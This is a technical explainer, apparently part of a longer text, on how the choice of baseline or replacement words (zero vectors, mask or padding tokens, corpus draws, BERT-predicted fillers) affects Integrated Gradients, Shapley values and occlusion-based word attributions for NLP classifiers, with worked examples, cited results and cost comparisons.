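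As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text. For each number in a word's embedding, the integral averages the gradient along this line, and the factor in front multiplies that average by how much the number changes. The word's score is usually the sum of these products over all the numbers in its embedding.

In this calculation, the baseline sets the distance for each number, determines where the method measures the gradients, and fixes the total, because the scores add up to f(e) − f(b).

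An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how much the score can depend on the baseline. Take a model with one input number whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0, so the gradient alone would give a score of 0. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from the baseline to the input and 0 on the second. The average gradient of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. With a baseline of 1, the output doesn't change along the path, so the score is 0.

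Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can assign different credit even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the first number all the credit because it is the smaller one along the whole path from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each number one half because neither can raise the output until the other is present. On text, the Shapley value uses inputs in which each word is either fully present or fully absent, while Integrated Gradients uses blends in which every word is, for example, 30% of the way from the filler's embedding to its own. These blended embeddings generally don't correspond to any word.

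A program approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with f(e) − f(b) and adding steps if the two don't match.

### The argument for zero

Sundararajan and colleagues set two conditions for a good baseline. The model's output on it should be near zero, so that the scores divide up the output for the actual input rather than its difference from the baseline output. The baseline should also contain no signal. The second condition is necessary because a photograph of a microscope could be altered slightly until an image classifier's score for "elephant" was zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the explanation of an elephant picture would also reflect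 features of the microscope.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends the zero vector for text, though it acknowledges that this isn't a valid text input. It argues that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so an embedding of length zero is the limit of unimportance. The paper used this baseline on a convolutional network that classified questions and on a translation system built from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes words in sequence. The explanations looked sensible. For example, "how many" counted as evidence for a numeric answer, and one explanation revealed that the name "charles" was a spurious cue for a yes/no question. But these results don't show that the zero vector is better than other baselines.

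The argument from short embeddings is weaker for BERT, because rescaling before the first layer removes most of the information about their length. Whether a near-zero output is neutral also depends on the labels and the output scale. For a classifier with a thousand kinds of object, a probability near zero for "elephant" means that the model detects no elephant. But for a review classifier with two labels, a probability near zero for "positive" means that the model strongly predicts "negative", so the neutral value is 0.5, or zero on a log-odds scale.

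### Padding against the mask token

Enguehard objects to padding because its untrained embedding could lie close to some words and far from others. If it lay near a word with a specific meaning, the scores would measure the difference from that word. During training, the mask token replaces many different words, so ideally its embedding is about equally close to all of them. The argument is plausible, but the distance between embeddings is weak evidence of how the later layers will respond.

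He tested both tokens on three related models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) and three collections of English reviews (SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes). Comprehensiveness measures how much the predicted probability falls after removing the top 20% of words by score, and higher is better. The table shows comprehensiveness for ordinary Integrated Gradients, with the padding result before the mask result.

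| Data | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.251 → 0.445 | 0.227 → 0.405 | 0.235 → 0.345 |
| IMDB | 0.186 → 0.534 | 0.169 → 0.441 | 0.117 → 0.302 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.208 → 0.341 | 0.151 → 0.354 | 0.201 → 0.307 |

The mask token did better in all nine cases, and again every time on sufficiency, the fall in probability when only the top words remain (lower is better). It also did better on a third metric, log-odds, but that metric is less reliable here. One of the methods compared multiplies each embedding by its gradient and uses no baseline, so its results should not depend on the token. On Rotten Tomatoes, its comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the same in both sets of results, but its log-odds for BERT changes from −0.438 to −0.806. This suggests that the log-odds test itself used the baseline token as a filler.

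The choice of token also reversed a comparison between methods. Sanyal and Ren's Discretized Integrated Gradients replaces the straight path of ordinary Integrated Gradients with one through points near actual words. It had higher comprehensiveness than ordinary Integrated Gradients in all nine cases with padding, but lower comprehensiveness in all nine with the mask token.

Enguehard's method, Sequential Integrated Gradients, changes one word at a time and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. It was much less sensitive to the choice of token. On SST2 with DistilBERT, its comprehensiveness was 0.466 with padding and 0.473 with the mask token. On RoBERTa, however, the method did somewhat worse with padding on all three datasets.

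This follows from the formula, in which the scores for the numbers in one word's embedding add up to the output on the real text minus the output with the filler in place of that word. Before normalisation, the method's word scores are therefore leave-one-out scores. The method uses 50 gradient calculations per word to approximate what leave-one-out computes with one extra run. The ordinary method starts from a text made entirely of fillers, so an unsuitable filler can distort its scores more.

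Sinha Roy and Kundu measured a model's output on texts that contained nothing but the baseline token:

| Length in tokens | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output on mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Output on padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

These outputs are not probabilities, since some exceed 1. For texts of 25 tokens or more, the mask token satisfies the near-zero condition and padding does not. If the output on a real 100-token review were 3, the scores would add up to 2.93 with the mask token and 1.88 with padding, which would leave 1.12 not attributed to any word. For very short texts, the two tokens are about equally bad.

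They then compared their own method, a variant of discretized Integrated Gradients that uses the mask token, with the ordinary and discretized methods on BERT and DistilBERT, and it usually scored better. But the discretized method uses padding, and their results for the ordinary method closely match Enguehard's results with padding. In his tests, the ordinary method with the mask token had higher comprehensiveness than their method on all three review datasets and both models. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but the change of baseline could account for much of the improvement.

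### A study that prefers zero

Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, reached a different conclusion about the mask token. They studied BERTAgent, a model based on RoBERTa that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals. They compared four baselines: zero, the mask token, padding and the mean of all embeddings in the vocabulary. The texts were 1,600 tweets about COVID-19, 1,500 sentences from film reviews, 1,335 sentences from women's stories about verbal abuse and 300 very short tweets.

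The mask token scored worst on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, by a small but statistically significant margin. Zero, padding and the mean performed about equally well on both metrics.

Padding and the mean did worse on the other two measurements. The output on a baseline-only text was generally lowest with the zero baseline. With padding and the mean, it peaked for short texts and levelled off at a high value for long ones, although both came closest to zero for texts of about 10 to 20 tokens. It is reasonable to require a low output here because agency can be positive or negative and zero is neutral. The approximation error, the gap between the sum of the scores and the correct total, was smallest with the mask token, slightly larger with the zero baseline and largest with padding and the mean. This error measures how accurately the program computed the integral, not how well the baseline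 stood in for a missing word. Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero baseline because it was among the best on every measurement.

Their results also bear on the dispute over the padding embedding. Enguehard gives a vector of zeros as an example of what this embedding might look like. If BERTAgent's padding embedding were zero, the padding and zero baselines would be identical, but the model's outputs on the two clearly differed.

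The two studies agree that the filler text at the start of the path matters, but disagree about whether the mask token is a good filler. Both used models from the RoBERTa family, so the architecture alone can't explain the disagreement. The tasks differ, with one model rating agency on a scale and the others sorting reviews into two classes. Fine-tuning may also have changed how each model responds to the mask token, which the fine-tuning texts never contained. Users would therefore have to test the mask token on their own fine-tuned model. The evidence against padding is more consistent, but it comes from BERT-type models and concerns texts that consist largely of padding.

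### Training a model to accept gaps

Another solution is to make gaps a normal part of training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model from Guide Labs with about 8 billion parameters. During training, a program replaces some tokens with the mask token, and the model has to restore them. The program divides each text into blocks and draws a masking rate between 0 and 1 for each block, so the model learns from blocks with almost no masks, blocks that are almost entirely masked, and everything in between, whereas BERT's masking rate stayed at around 12%.

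Madsen and colleagues argue that attribution scores should be computed only from altered inputs that the model was trained to handle. Otherwise, they say, the change in output reflects how the model extrapolates rather than what the missing word contributed. They say that Steerling-8B has learned to represent "no information at this position" with its mask token. They claim that autoregressive models, which learn to predict each token from the ones before it, have no such baseline because they never learned to treat zero vectors or padding as missing information.

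This is true of ordinary next-token training, but a developer could add gaps during further training. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work that did so in fine-tuning.

Their scoring method uses only part of this advantage. They define a word's score as the change in output when the mask token replaces the word, which is leave-one-out. But they compute scores with Integrated Gradients, using the mask embedding as the baseline. They say its path runs through states the model was trained on, but training covers only the two ends, the mask token and the real word, and not the blends between them. Leave-one-out or Shapley values with the mask token would use only inputs of the kind that occur in training.

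### Testing whether a baseline removes a word

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, propose a test that doesn't depend on whether a baseline looks natural to a person. Different networks respond to different things, so an odd-looking filler may be harmless in one of them and a sensible-looking one may add a signal. The test instead breaks the output down into the effects of combinations of words. The effect of a combination S is

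$$U_S = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L)$$

For one word, this is the change in output from adding the word to an empty text. For two words, it is their joint output minus the output for the empty text and the effect of each word alone. In the first "not bad" example, v was 0.5 for the empty text, 0.4 for "not", 0.1 for "bad" and 0.7 for both. The effects are −0.1 for "not", −0.4 for "bad" and 0.7 for the pair. The Shapley value divides each combination's effect equally among its words, so "not" gets −0.1 + 0.35 = 0.25 and "bad" gets −0.4 + 0.35 = −0.05, as before.

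A good baseline should switch off every combination that includes the absent word and create no new ones. Ren and colleagues show what happens otherwise with the model

$$f = w\,(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$$

and the input x_p = 3, x_q = 4, for which the output is w. The correct baseline values are 2 and 3, since either one makes the product zero. If someone uses 1 for both, the model and the input stay the same, but the values change:

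| Inputs present | v with baselines 2 and 3 | v with baselines 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2w |
| p | 0 | −2w |
| q | 0 | −w |
| both | w | w |

With the correct baselines, the only effect is w, for the pair p and q, and each input gets a Shapley value of 0.5w. With the wrong baselines, the effects are 2w for the empty input, −4w for p, −3w for q and 6w for the pair, so the Shapley values become −w for p and 0 for q. In general, m wrong baseline values can split one combination into as many as 2^m combinations.

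Ren and colleagues applied the test to networks that classify images. They computed a ratio that combines the original effects that survive masking with the new effects it creates, so lower is better. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a baseline of zeros scored 1.17 and the mean scored 0.30. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, zeros did better than the mean, scoring 0.66 against 0.80. Conditional draws scored 0.38 on MNIST and 0.40 on CIFAR-10. The best scores, 0.22 on MNIST and 0.12 on CIFAR-10, came from baseline values learned for each network to give the simplest set of effects. They note that learning these values takes a lot of computing time.

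These experiments show that the same fixed value can work well in one setting and badly in another, but not which filler is best for text. The test also assumes that the simplest set of effects is the correct one. A review classifier may really respond to "bad" alone and respond differently to "not bad". A baseline that removed the effect of "bad" would then do better on the test while hiding how the model really behaves. The learned baselines were also optimised for simplicity, which partly explains their low ratios.

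The test is easy to run on a language model for a short phrase, because ten words have only 1,024 subsets. A long text would require sampling subsets.

### When a fixed token is good enough

The main practical argument for a fixed token is that it requires fewer runs of the model. Leave-one-out on a 20-word sentence takes 21 runs with a fixed token, but would take 1,001 if each missing word needed 50 random replacements. Estimating Shapley values from 200 subsets would take 10,000 runs instead of 200.

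A fixed token also adds no sampling noise. With the same model and software settings, leave-one-out gives the same scores on every run, apart from tiny rounding differences. Other people can therefore reproduce the scores, and a developer can attribute a changed score to a changed model. LIME and estimated Shapley values still vary between runs because they sample which words to remove. Zaman and Belinkov, for example, used 50 altered texts for LIME and 25 random orders for Shapley values.

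But repeatable scores can still be consistently wrong. If the model treats the filler as a negative word, more runs reduce sampling noise but don't correct the resulting error. A few checks that take little compute can reveal this error.

One check is to repeat Sinha Roy and Kundu's measurement on the model in question, using filler-only texts as long as the text to explain. If the output is far from neutral or changes a lot with length, the filler has an effect of its own. This matters most for Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, since both use the text with every word missing. Leave-one-out doesn't use that text, so a more relevant check is to replace words that should hardly matter, such as "the". If replacing "the" changes the output about as much as replacing "superb", the filler or the gap is probably causing the change.

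Another check is to recompute the scores with a second reasonable filler, such as the mask token instead of padding. The total should change, because the model gives different outputs for the two baselines. If the top-ranked words change order or a large score changes sign, the result depends on the filler, and a user shouldn't report it as a fact about the model alone. Agreement between the two fillers is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the model may respond to both in the same abnormal way.

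## Drawing replacement words from a corpus

A padding token has its own effect on the output, and every score includes that effect. Another method is to fill the gaps with ordinary words drawn independently from a corpus and average the outputs over repeated draws, so that no single replacement determines the result. The average still depends on the corpus, how the words are drawn, and the number of draws.

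### The procedure

To estimate v(S) with independent draws:

1. Choose a corpus. The scores will explain how the text differs from the texts in it.
2. Tokenise the corpus with the model's own tokenizer, so that the model can receive every replacement.
3. Choose the sampling unit, such as a single word or all the missing words of one sentence.
4. Keep the words in S where they are and put drawn words in the gaps.
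5. Run the model on the altered text and record the output.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with new draws and average the outputs.

Jumelet and Zuidema drew replacement words from a corpus for a RoBERTa model that judges whether English sentences are acceptable. They took 100,000 sentences from the Google Books corpus, tokenised them with RoBERTa's tokenizer and counted the tokens. Sampling from such counts is fast because it needs no second language model.

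### Four sampling units

The same paper defines four kinds of draw, which preserve different amounts of the structure of real text.

| Sampling unit | What the program draws | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Word by overall frequency | a separate word for each gap, from counts over the whole corpus | how common each word is |
| Word by position | a separate word for each gap, from counts at that position | how common each word is at that point in a text |
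| Joint draw | all the missing words, from the same positions in one real sentence | how the missing words depend on each other |
| Whole baseline text | a complete text, which serves as the baseline for a full set of scores | the entire text at the start of the calculation |

In the "not bad" example, drawing each replacement word separately by position instead of jointly lowers the value of the empty text from 0.828 to 0.576. This raises the Shapley value of "not" from 0.021 to 0.147 and that of "bad" from −0.049 to 0.077, changing the sign for "bad". The values with one word absent stay the same because only one word is drawn, so leave-one-out would give the same results either way.

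Drawing replacement words by overall frequency would be worse here. Half of all the words in this corpus are "not" or "very", so replacing both words in a text would produce phrases such as "good not" or "very very", which the corpus never contains, three quarters of the time. In longer texts, position probably matters most near the beginning, where words like "I" and "The" are especially common.

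Chen and colleagues suggest that joint draws are more common than separate draws because they assume less independence. Joint draws also recovered more of the rules in Jumelet and Zuidema's bracket-matching test.

### Averaging whole explanations

Computing Shapley values separately for each whole baseline text and then averaging them gives the same result as joint draws. Averaging Integrated Gradients scores this way gives expected gradients. Erion, Janizek and colleagues introduced this method in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors and expected gradients* (2019) to avoid having to pick one baseline. Their example is an image with a black baseline. Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the distance from the baseline, so a black pixel always scores zero, even if the object in the picture is black.

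Let e′ be the embeddings of a text drawn from the corpus, and let α be a random number between 0 and 1. The score for number j in the embedding of word i is

$$\text{EG}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{e',\,\alpha}\left[(e_{ij} - e'_{ij})\,\frac{\partial f\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_{ij}}\right]$$

Running Integrated Gradients with 50 steps for each of 100 baseline texts would take 5,000 gradient calculations. Expected gradients samples a new baseline text and a new point on the path for every calculation, so one set of samples averages over both the texts and the points. The scores add up to the output for the real text minus the mean output over the corpus, as do Shapley values when the replacement words are drawn jointly.

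Expected gradients beat ordinary Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 benchmark measures on artificial data, though often by small margins, such as 3.731 against 3.667 on one measure. Erion and colleagues also applied the method to images, gene expression and health records, but not to text. For text, the method guarantees only that the path starts at a real example, since the rest of the path still runs through blended embeddings.

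### How many draws are enough

An average over a few draws is only an estimate. When "not" is present and "bad" is absent, the second word is "bad" in 30% of the draws, which gives an output of 0.8, and "good" in 70%, which gives 0.2. The mean is 0.38 and the standard deviation of a single output is

$$\sigma = (0.8 - 0.2)\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 0.275$$

The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true mean, is σ divided by the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws. The standard error is 0.087 with 10 draws, 0.027 with 100, and 0.01 with 756.

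Whether 10 draws are enough depends on the size of the score. The leave-one-out score of "bad" is 0.8 − 0.38 = 0.42, so a standard error of 0.087 leaves little doubt about its sign. If the score were 0.05, the same error would be larger than the score and leave its sign uncertain. A program can calculate the standard error from the same draws, and reports of the scores should include it.

### One new text for every order

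*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) shows that Shapley values can be estimated with a single draw for each subset used, rather than the hundreds needed to compute each v(S) accurately. To score a word, the algorithm picks a random order for the words and a random text to supply the replacements. It then builds two altered texts. Both keep the original words that come before the scored word in the random order, and one also keeps the scored word. All other words come from the random text. The difference between the model's outputs on the two texts is one sample, and the word's score is the average of many samples.

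Suppose the algorithm is evaluating "bad" and the random phrase is "very good". If "not" comes first in the order, the algorithm compares "not bad" with "not good" and gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If "bad" comes first, it compares "very bad" with "very good" and gets 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

Neither number is close to the true score of −0.049, but the samples are right on average. The Shapley value is an average over orders, and each v(S) in it is an average over texts. It is therefore an average over all pairs of an order and a text, so the result from a randomly chosen pair is an unbiased estimate of it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko gave every feature value the same probability, which for text would make a rare surname as likely as "the", but the argument also holds with corpus frequencies.

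The samples are noisy, though. Those for "bad" have a standard deviation of 0.586, so reducing the standard error to half the score takes about 570 samples. Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate that, in the worst case for a probability output, about 65,000 samples per feature put 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value, regardless of the number of features. In their experiments with small artificial datasets, about 1,000 samples per feature gave reasonably low errors.

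### Reusing draws and model runs

Both texts in a sample take their replacements from the same random text. This usually reduces noise, because a replacement text full of praise raises both outputs and the subtraction cancels most of the effect. If each output has a standard deviation of 0.275 and sharing gives them a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 0.39 for separate replacements. Sharing can also increase noise. When "bad" comes first in the example, "very" lowers one output and raises the other, so sharing increases the variance of the difference from 0.134 to 0.171.

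A program can also reuse model runs. It can start from the drawn text "very good", with an output of 0.9, and put the real words back one at a time. Putting in "bad" gives "very bad", with an output of 0.1, and then putting in "not" gives the real text, "not bad", with an output of 0.8. "Bad" therefore gets −0.8 and "not" gets +0.7. These add up to −0.1, the difference between the outputs for the real text and the drawn one. For a 20-word text, one such pass takes 21 runs and yields a sample for every word, whereas scoring the words one by one would take 40.

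The drawback is that every word gets the same number of samples. Scoring words separately lets the program use more runs for the words whose samples vary most. In tests by Chen and colleagues, methods that did this converged fastest on a dataset with 280 features, many of which probably had little effect. A long document may resemble that dataset.

Sankaran (2026), in *SHAP Computation*, a set of course notes, explains another way to reduce noise. If two samples tend to err in opposite directions, their average varies less than that of two unrelated samples. A program can produce such pairs by running each order both forwards and backwards. With "very good" as the replacement text, the two orders give "bad" −0.8 and +0.6, which average −0.1. About 25 such pairs are as accurate as the 570 single samples. A real text would benefit less, because this example has only two words, so each pair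 covers every order.

Many programs draw one set of background texts, perhaps 100, and use the whole set for every S. Every word is then scored against the same texts, which makes the scores easier to compare, and reusing the set when the program is rerun removes one source of variation. But adding more orders brings the scores closer to the correct values for those texts, not for the whole corpus. For small sets, Chen and colleagues recommend clustering the corpus to cover it better than a random selection would.

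### Probabilities and log-odds

A single draw is no longer enough if the program transforms the average. Some users prefer to explain log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because probabilities bunch together near 0 and 1. They might define v(S) as the log-odds of the mean probability. For "not" alone, the mean probability is 0.38, so v(S) is −0.49.

With one draw, the probability is either 0.8 or 0.2, so the log-odds are +1.39 or −1.39. Weighted by their chances, these average −0.55. This differs from the log-odds of the average probability because the logarithm is a curved function. With 10 draws per estimate, the expected result is −0.51, which is closer but still wrong. Running more orders does not help, because every order repeats the same error.

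The gap grows as the model's outputs get closer to 0 or 1. If the two outputs were 0.999 and 0.001, the log-odds of the mean output would be −0.85, while the log-odds of single draws would average −2.76.

One way to address this bias is to average many draws for each S before taking the logarithm. The other is to treat the log-odds as the model's output, so that v(S) is the mean of the log-odds. A single draw per order then gives an unbiased estimate, but of a different quantity, −0.55 instead of −0.49. Researchers should report which method they used.

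### The cost for a 20-word text

| Calculation | Runs with a fixed token | Runs with independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 21 | 2,001 (100 draws per word) |
| Shapley values from all subsets | 1,048,576 | about 105 million (100 draws per subset) |
| Shapley values from 25 random orders | 477 | 501 (one new text per order) |

At a millisecond per run, the calculation over all subsets would take about 17 minutes with a fixed token and 29 hours with randomly drawn words. With random orders, the two methods take nearly the same time. The fixed token is slightly faster because it gives the same empty text every time, so the program needs to run the model on that text only once.

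With padding, the samples for "bad" vary only because the order varies, and their variance is 0.226. Drawing replacement words raises the variance to 0.343, so the same accuracy requires about 1.5 times as many random orders. The often-quoted hundredfold increase in computation from random replacement therefore applies to leave-one-out and to programs that estimate each v(S) separately, but not to Shapley values estimated from random orders.

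### Problems with real text

Word pieces make it hard to swap one word for another. If a program draws tokens, it may put the second half of "Krusty" after the first half of some other word. If it draws whole words, a one-token word may replace a two-token word, which shifts the position of every later token. Drawing only replacements with the same number of tokens avoids both problems but favours common words wherever the gap is one token long. Jumelet and Zuidema left out test sentences with split words, mainly because the pieces were hard to match with a grammatical analysis. This exclusion and a length limit of 14 reduced their test set to about 60% of its original size.

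Differences in text length complicate joint draws and the use of whole texts as baselines. According to its documentation, the *Shapley Value Sampling* routine in Captum, a widely used attribution library, requires a baseline with the same dimensions as the input. A corpus text that is too short needs padding, which brings back the filler that the draws were supposed to replace. One that is too long needs cutting and may then start or stop mid-sentence. Using only texts of the right length changes the mix of texts, since short reviews, for example, may be angrier than long ones.

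Captum's routine accepts one baseline text at a time, so averaging over a corpus requires running it repeatedly. If the user supplies no baseline, the routine uses zero. For a model that takes token IDs as input, zero is the ID of the padding token in BERT's vocabulary and of the exclamation mark in GPT-2's.

Ungrammatical mixtures are common with every sampling unit. For example, keeping "plot" and "bad" from "the plot is not bad" and taking the other words from "we never finished our meal" gives "we plot finished our bad". The replacement words come from a real sentence, but they don't fit the words that were kept. More draws make the average more precise, but they don't make the individual texts more natural.

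The choice of corpus can change the scores as much as the choice of sampling unit. If the replacements for "not bad" come from harsh reviews, in which 67% of the phrases are "very bad", 27% are "not good", and "not bad" and "very good" make up 3% each, then with joint draws the value of the empty text is 0.172 instead of 0.828. "Not" then scores 0.469 and "bad" 0.159, compared with 0.021 and −0.049 for the original corpus. Both sets of scores are correct. The original scores explain why the model rates this review slightly below a typical review, and the new ones explain why the model rates it far above a typical harsh review. In a medical example from Chen and colleagues, drawing baselines only from older men gives scores that explain how a patient's predicted risk differs from that of older men.

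The texts the model will handle in use are a sensible default source of replacement words. Using a general corpus such as Google Books means comparing a film review with sentences that no reviewer would write, so the scores may mostly reflect the fact that the text is a review.

**Replacement words also affect the output themselves.** Suppose a model gives a glowing review 0.95, and removing "the" wouldn't change that. If 5% of the drawn words are insults that lower the output by 0.6, and the rest change nothing, "the" scores 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. That score comes entirely from the insults. Words of praise can't offset them, because the output can rise by at most 0.05. In texts that the model rates very confidently, unimportant words therefore tend to get small scores in favour of the prediction. As with a fixed token, the scores of words like "the" show how large this effect is, and other scores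 of similar size are not very reliable.

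## Drawing replacement words that fit the sentence

Replacement words drawn without regard to the rest of the sentence often produce text that nobody would write. Two methods from 2020, input marginalization and OLM, avoid this by drawing replacements from a second model, the masked language model BERT, which predicts them from the remaining words. Both methods use these replacements to compute leave-one-out scores.

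### Input marginalization

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how a fixed filler can go wrong. A classifier gave the review "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability to 0.890, so the comma would score 0.089. Replacing it with "a" hardly changes the output (0.977), while "not" lowers it to 0.457. BERT gives "a" a 0.009 chance of appearing there and "not" only a 0.002 chance. Weighted by these chances, the two replacements together lower the output by about 0.001.

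To score word i, the method works as follows:

1. Put the mask token in place of the word and run BERT, which returns a probability for each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary.
2. Keep the candidates with a probability above 0.00001.
3. Put each of them in the gap and run the classifier.
4. Average the outputs, weighted by BERT's probabilities.
5. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original output.

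Write x₋ᵢ for the text without word i, C for the candidates that remain after step 2, and q(c) for BERT's probability of candidate c given x₋ᵢ. Then

$$m_i = \frac{\sum_{c \in C} q(c)\, f(x_{-i}, c)}{\sum_{c \in C} q(c)}, \qquad \text{score}_i = \log_2 \frac{f(x)}{1 - f(x)} - \log_2 \frac{m_i}{1 - m_i}$$

A score of 1 means that the original word doubles the odds of the label compared with the average replacement. Only BERT receives the mask token, and the classifier always gets a text with a real token in the gap. The original word is usually one of the candidate replacements.

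### OLM

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, raise a similar concern about grammar. Suppose a classifier labels every ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece" would lower the output because "It's a" is ungrammatical. Deletions would then almost always look important in positive reviews and almost never in negative ones.

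Their method samples 100 replacements c₁, …, c₁₀₀ from BERT's distribution for the gap and subtracts the mean output from the original one:

$$\text{OLM}_i = f(x) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100} f(x_{-i}, c_k)$$

OLM uses sampling to estimate the same conditional mean as input marginalization, but it compares probabilities instead of log-odds. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error with 100 samples is 0.04. The variant OLM-S reports the standard deviation itself, which measures how much the output depends on the word in that position, regardless of which word is there now.

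OLM scores a word by comparing it with likely replacements, not by how positive it is on its own, so a negative word can count as evidence for a positive label. In *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021), Harbecke applied OLM to "good film, but very glum", which a classifier rated positive with a probability of 0.98. "Glum" came out as evidence for the positive label. BERT drew "bad" as the replacement in 26 of 100 samples, and "bad" cut the probability to 0.003, which alone adds about 0.25 to the score of "glum".

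### The first results

Kim and colleagues tested input marginalization on three classifiers of film reviews from SST2 (a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT) and on an LSTM trained on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They made their numerical comparisons on SST2:

- They replaced the top-ranked words with draws from BERT until 20% of the text had changed, and measured the area under the curve of the predicted probability. Lower is better. Input marginalization averaged 0.497 over 700 sentences, the unknown token 0.517 and padding 0.528.
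- In 100 sentences, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 72% of the words that people had labelled as carrying the sentiment, compared with 64% for padding.
- Over 500 explanations, words that people had labelled neutral scored 0.053 on average, compared with 0.175 for padding.

The first comparison uses BERT both to compute the scores and to test them, which favours input marginalization, as later experiments by Pham and colleagues confirmed. The third comparison is also weaker than it looks, because many neutral words, such as "the" and "of", are easy to predict from their context, and conditional draws give predictable words low scores regardless of how the classifier uses them.

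Harbecke and Alt asked only whether OLM gives different scores from other methods. The average correlation between its scores and those from deletion was 0.60 on MNLI (sentence pairs again), 0.52 on SST2 and 0.25 on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The substitute therefore matters, but a low correlation doesn't show which method is wrong. In Harbecke's thesis, even deletion and the unknown token, both fixed substitutes, had a correlation of only 0.35 on CoLA.

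These are early results on small classifiers. In 2025, Lu extended the comparison from leave-one-out to Shapley values and from two tasks to four (sentiment, sentence pairs, intent and topic), but still used BERT and RoBERTa as the classifiers.

### Shorter lists of candidates

Running the classifier on BERT's whole vocabulary for every word would be very slow. Kim and colleagues measured how closely the scores from shorter lists match those from the full list. The last column gives the computation needed for a text of 20 tokens.

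| Candidates kept | Average number per token | Correlation with full list | Classifier runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30,522 | 1 | 610,440 |
| Probability above 0.00001 | 791 | 0.9999 | 15,820 |
| Probability above 0.001 | 33 | 0.9928 | 660 |
| The 100 likeliest | 100 | 0.9823 | 2,000 |

A threshold is more efficient than a fixed number of candidates because it keeps more candidates when BERT spreads probability across more words. With 33 candidates on average, the threshold matched the full calculation better than a fixed list of 100.

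Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, kept only the ten most likely tokens, which held 81% of the probability on SST2 on average. They reached the same conclusions about which methods do better, but the scores for single words were less stable. On SST2, the average correlation with the threshold version was 0.72. In a review that called a documentary "emotionally diluted", the score of "emotionally" rose from 0.40 to 4.08.

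The division in the formula for mᵢ is essential when the list of candidates is short. Kim and colleagues' published pseudocode omits it, which does little harm at their threshold. But suppose ten candidates hold 81% of the probability and all leave the output at 0.99. Without the division, the average would be 0.80 instead of 0.99, and a word with no effect would score 4.6.

### Several gaps in one sentence

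LIME removes half the words of a text on average, and Shapley values require every possible number of gaps. For two gaps, i and j, input marginalization multiplies two of BERT's predictions:

$$q(c_i, c_j \mid x_{-ij}) = q(c_j \mid x_{-ij})\; q(c_i \mid x_{-ij}, c_j)$$

BERT first predicts word j with both positions masked. The program then fills in c_j and runs BERT again to predict word i. With 791 candidates per gap, two gaps give about 626,000 combinations and ten give about 10²⁹, so a program has to sample completions.

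When BERT fills all the gaps in one run, it predicts each masked word separately. If a text could equally well be about Hong Kong or New York and both words of the name are missing, this produces "Hong York" or "New Kong" half the time. Drawing corpus words separately for each gap causes the same kind of mismatch. Filling the gaps one after another with BERT avoids these mismatches because each prediction depends on the words already filled in.

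Filling each gap takes one run of BERT. When a program adds the words of a 20-word text back one at a time, the visible words change at every step, so the program has to fill the remaining gaps again. This takes 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 runs of BERT, on top of the classifier runs. Repeating the process for 25 random orders takes 5,250 runs of BERT.

Pham and colleagues used less computation when they combined BERT with LIME, filling each gap with only the most likely word. They found that filling the gaps all at once or one at a time gave similar results. They justify using one word by its high probability, at least 0.81 on average. But that figure comes from texts with a single gap, and only from cases where BERT guessed the original word. When half the text is missing, the most likely word usually has a much lower probability, and one completion gives little information about the average over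 all of them.

A program that samples completions should also weight them equally. Likely completions already turn up more often, so weighting them by probability would count the probability twice. Chen, Jiang and Tu (2024), in *Using Interpretation Methods for Model Enhancement*, had a related problem when they selected likely words for several gaps and multiplied their probabilities, because one completion often outweighed all the others. If one completion has a probability of 0.9 for each of five words and another has 0.3, the products differ by a factor of 243. They averaged the probabilities instead, which reduces the factor to 3, but the result is no longer a conditional mean.

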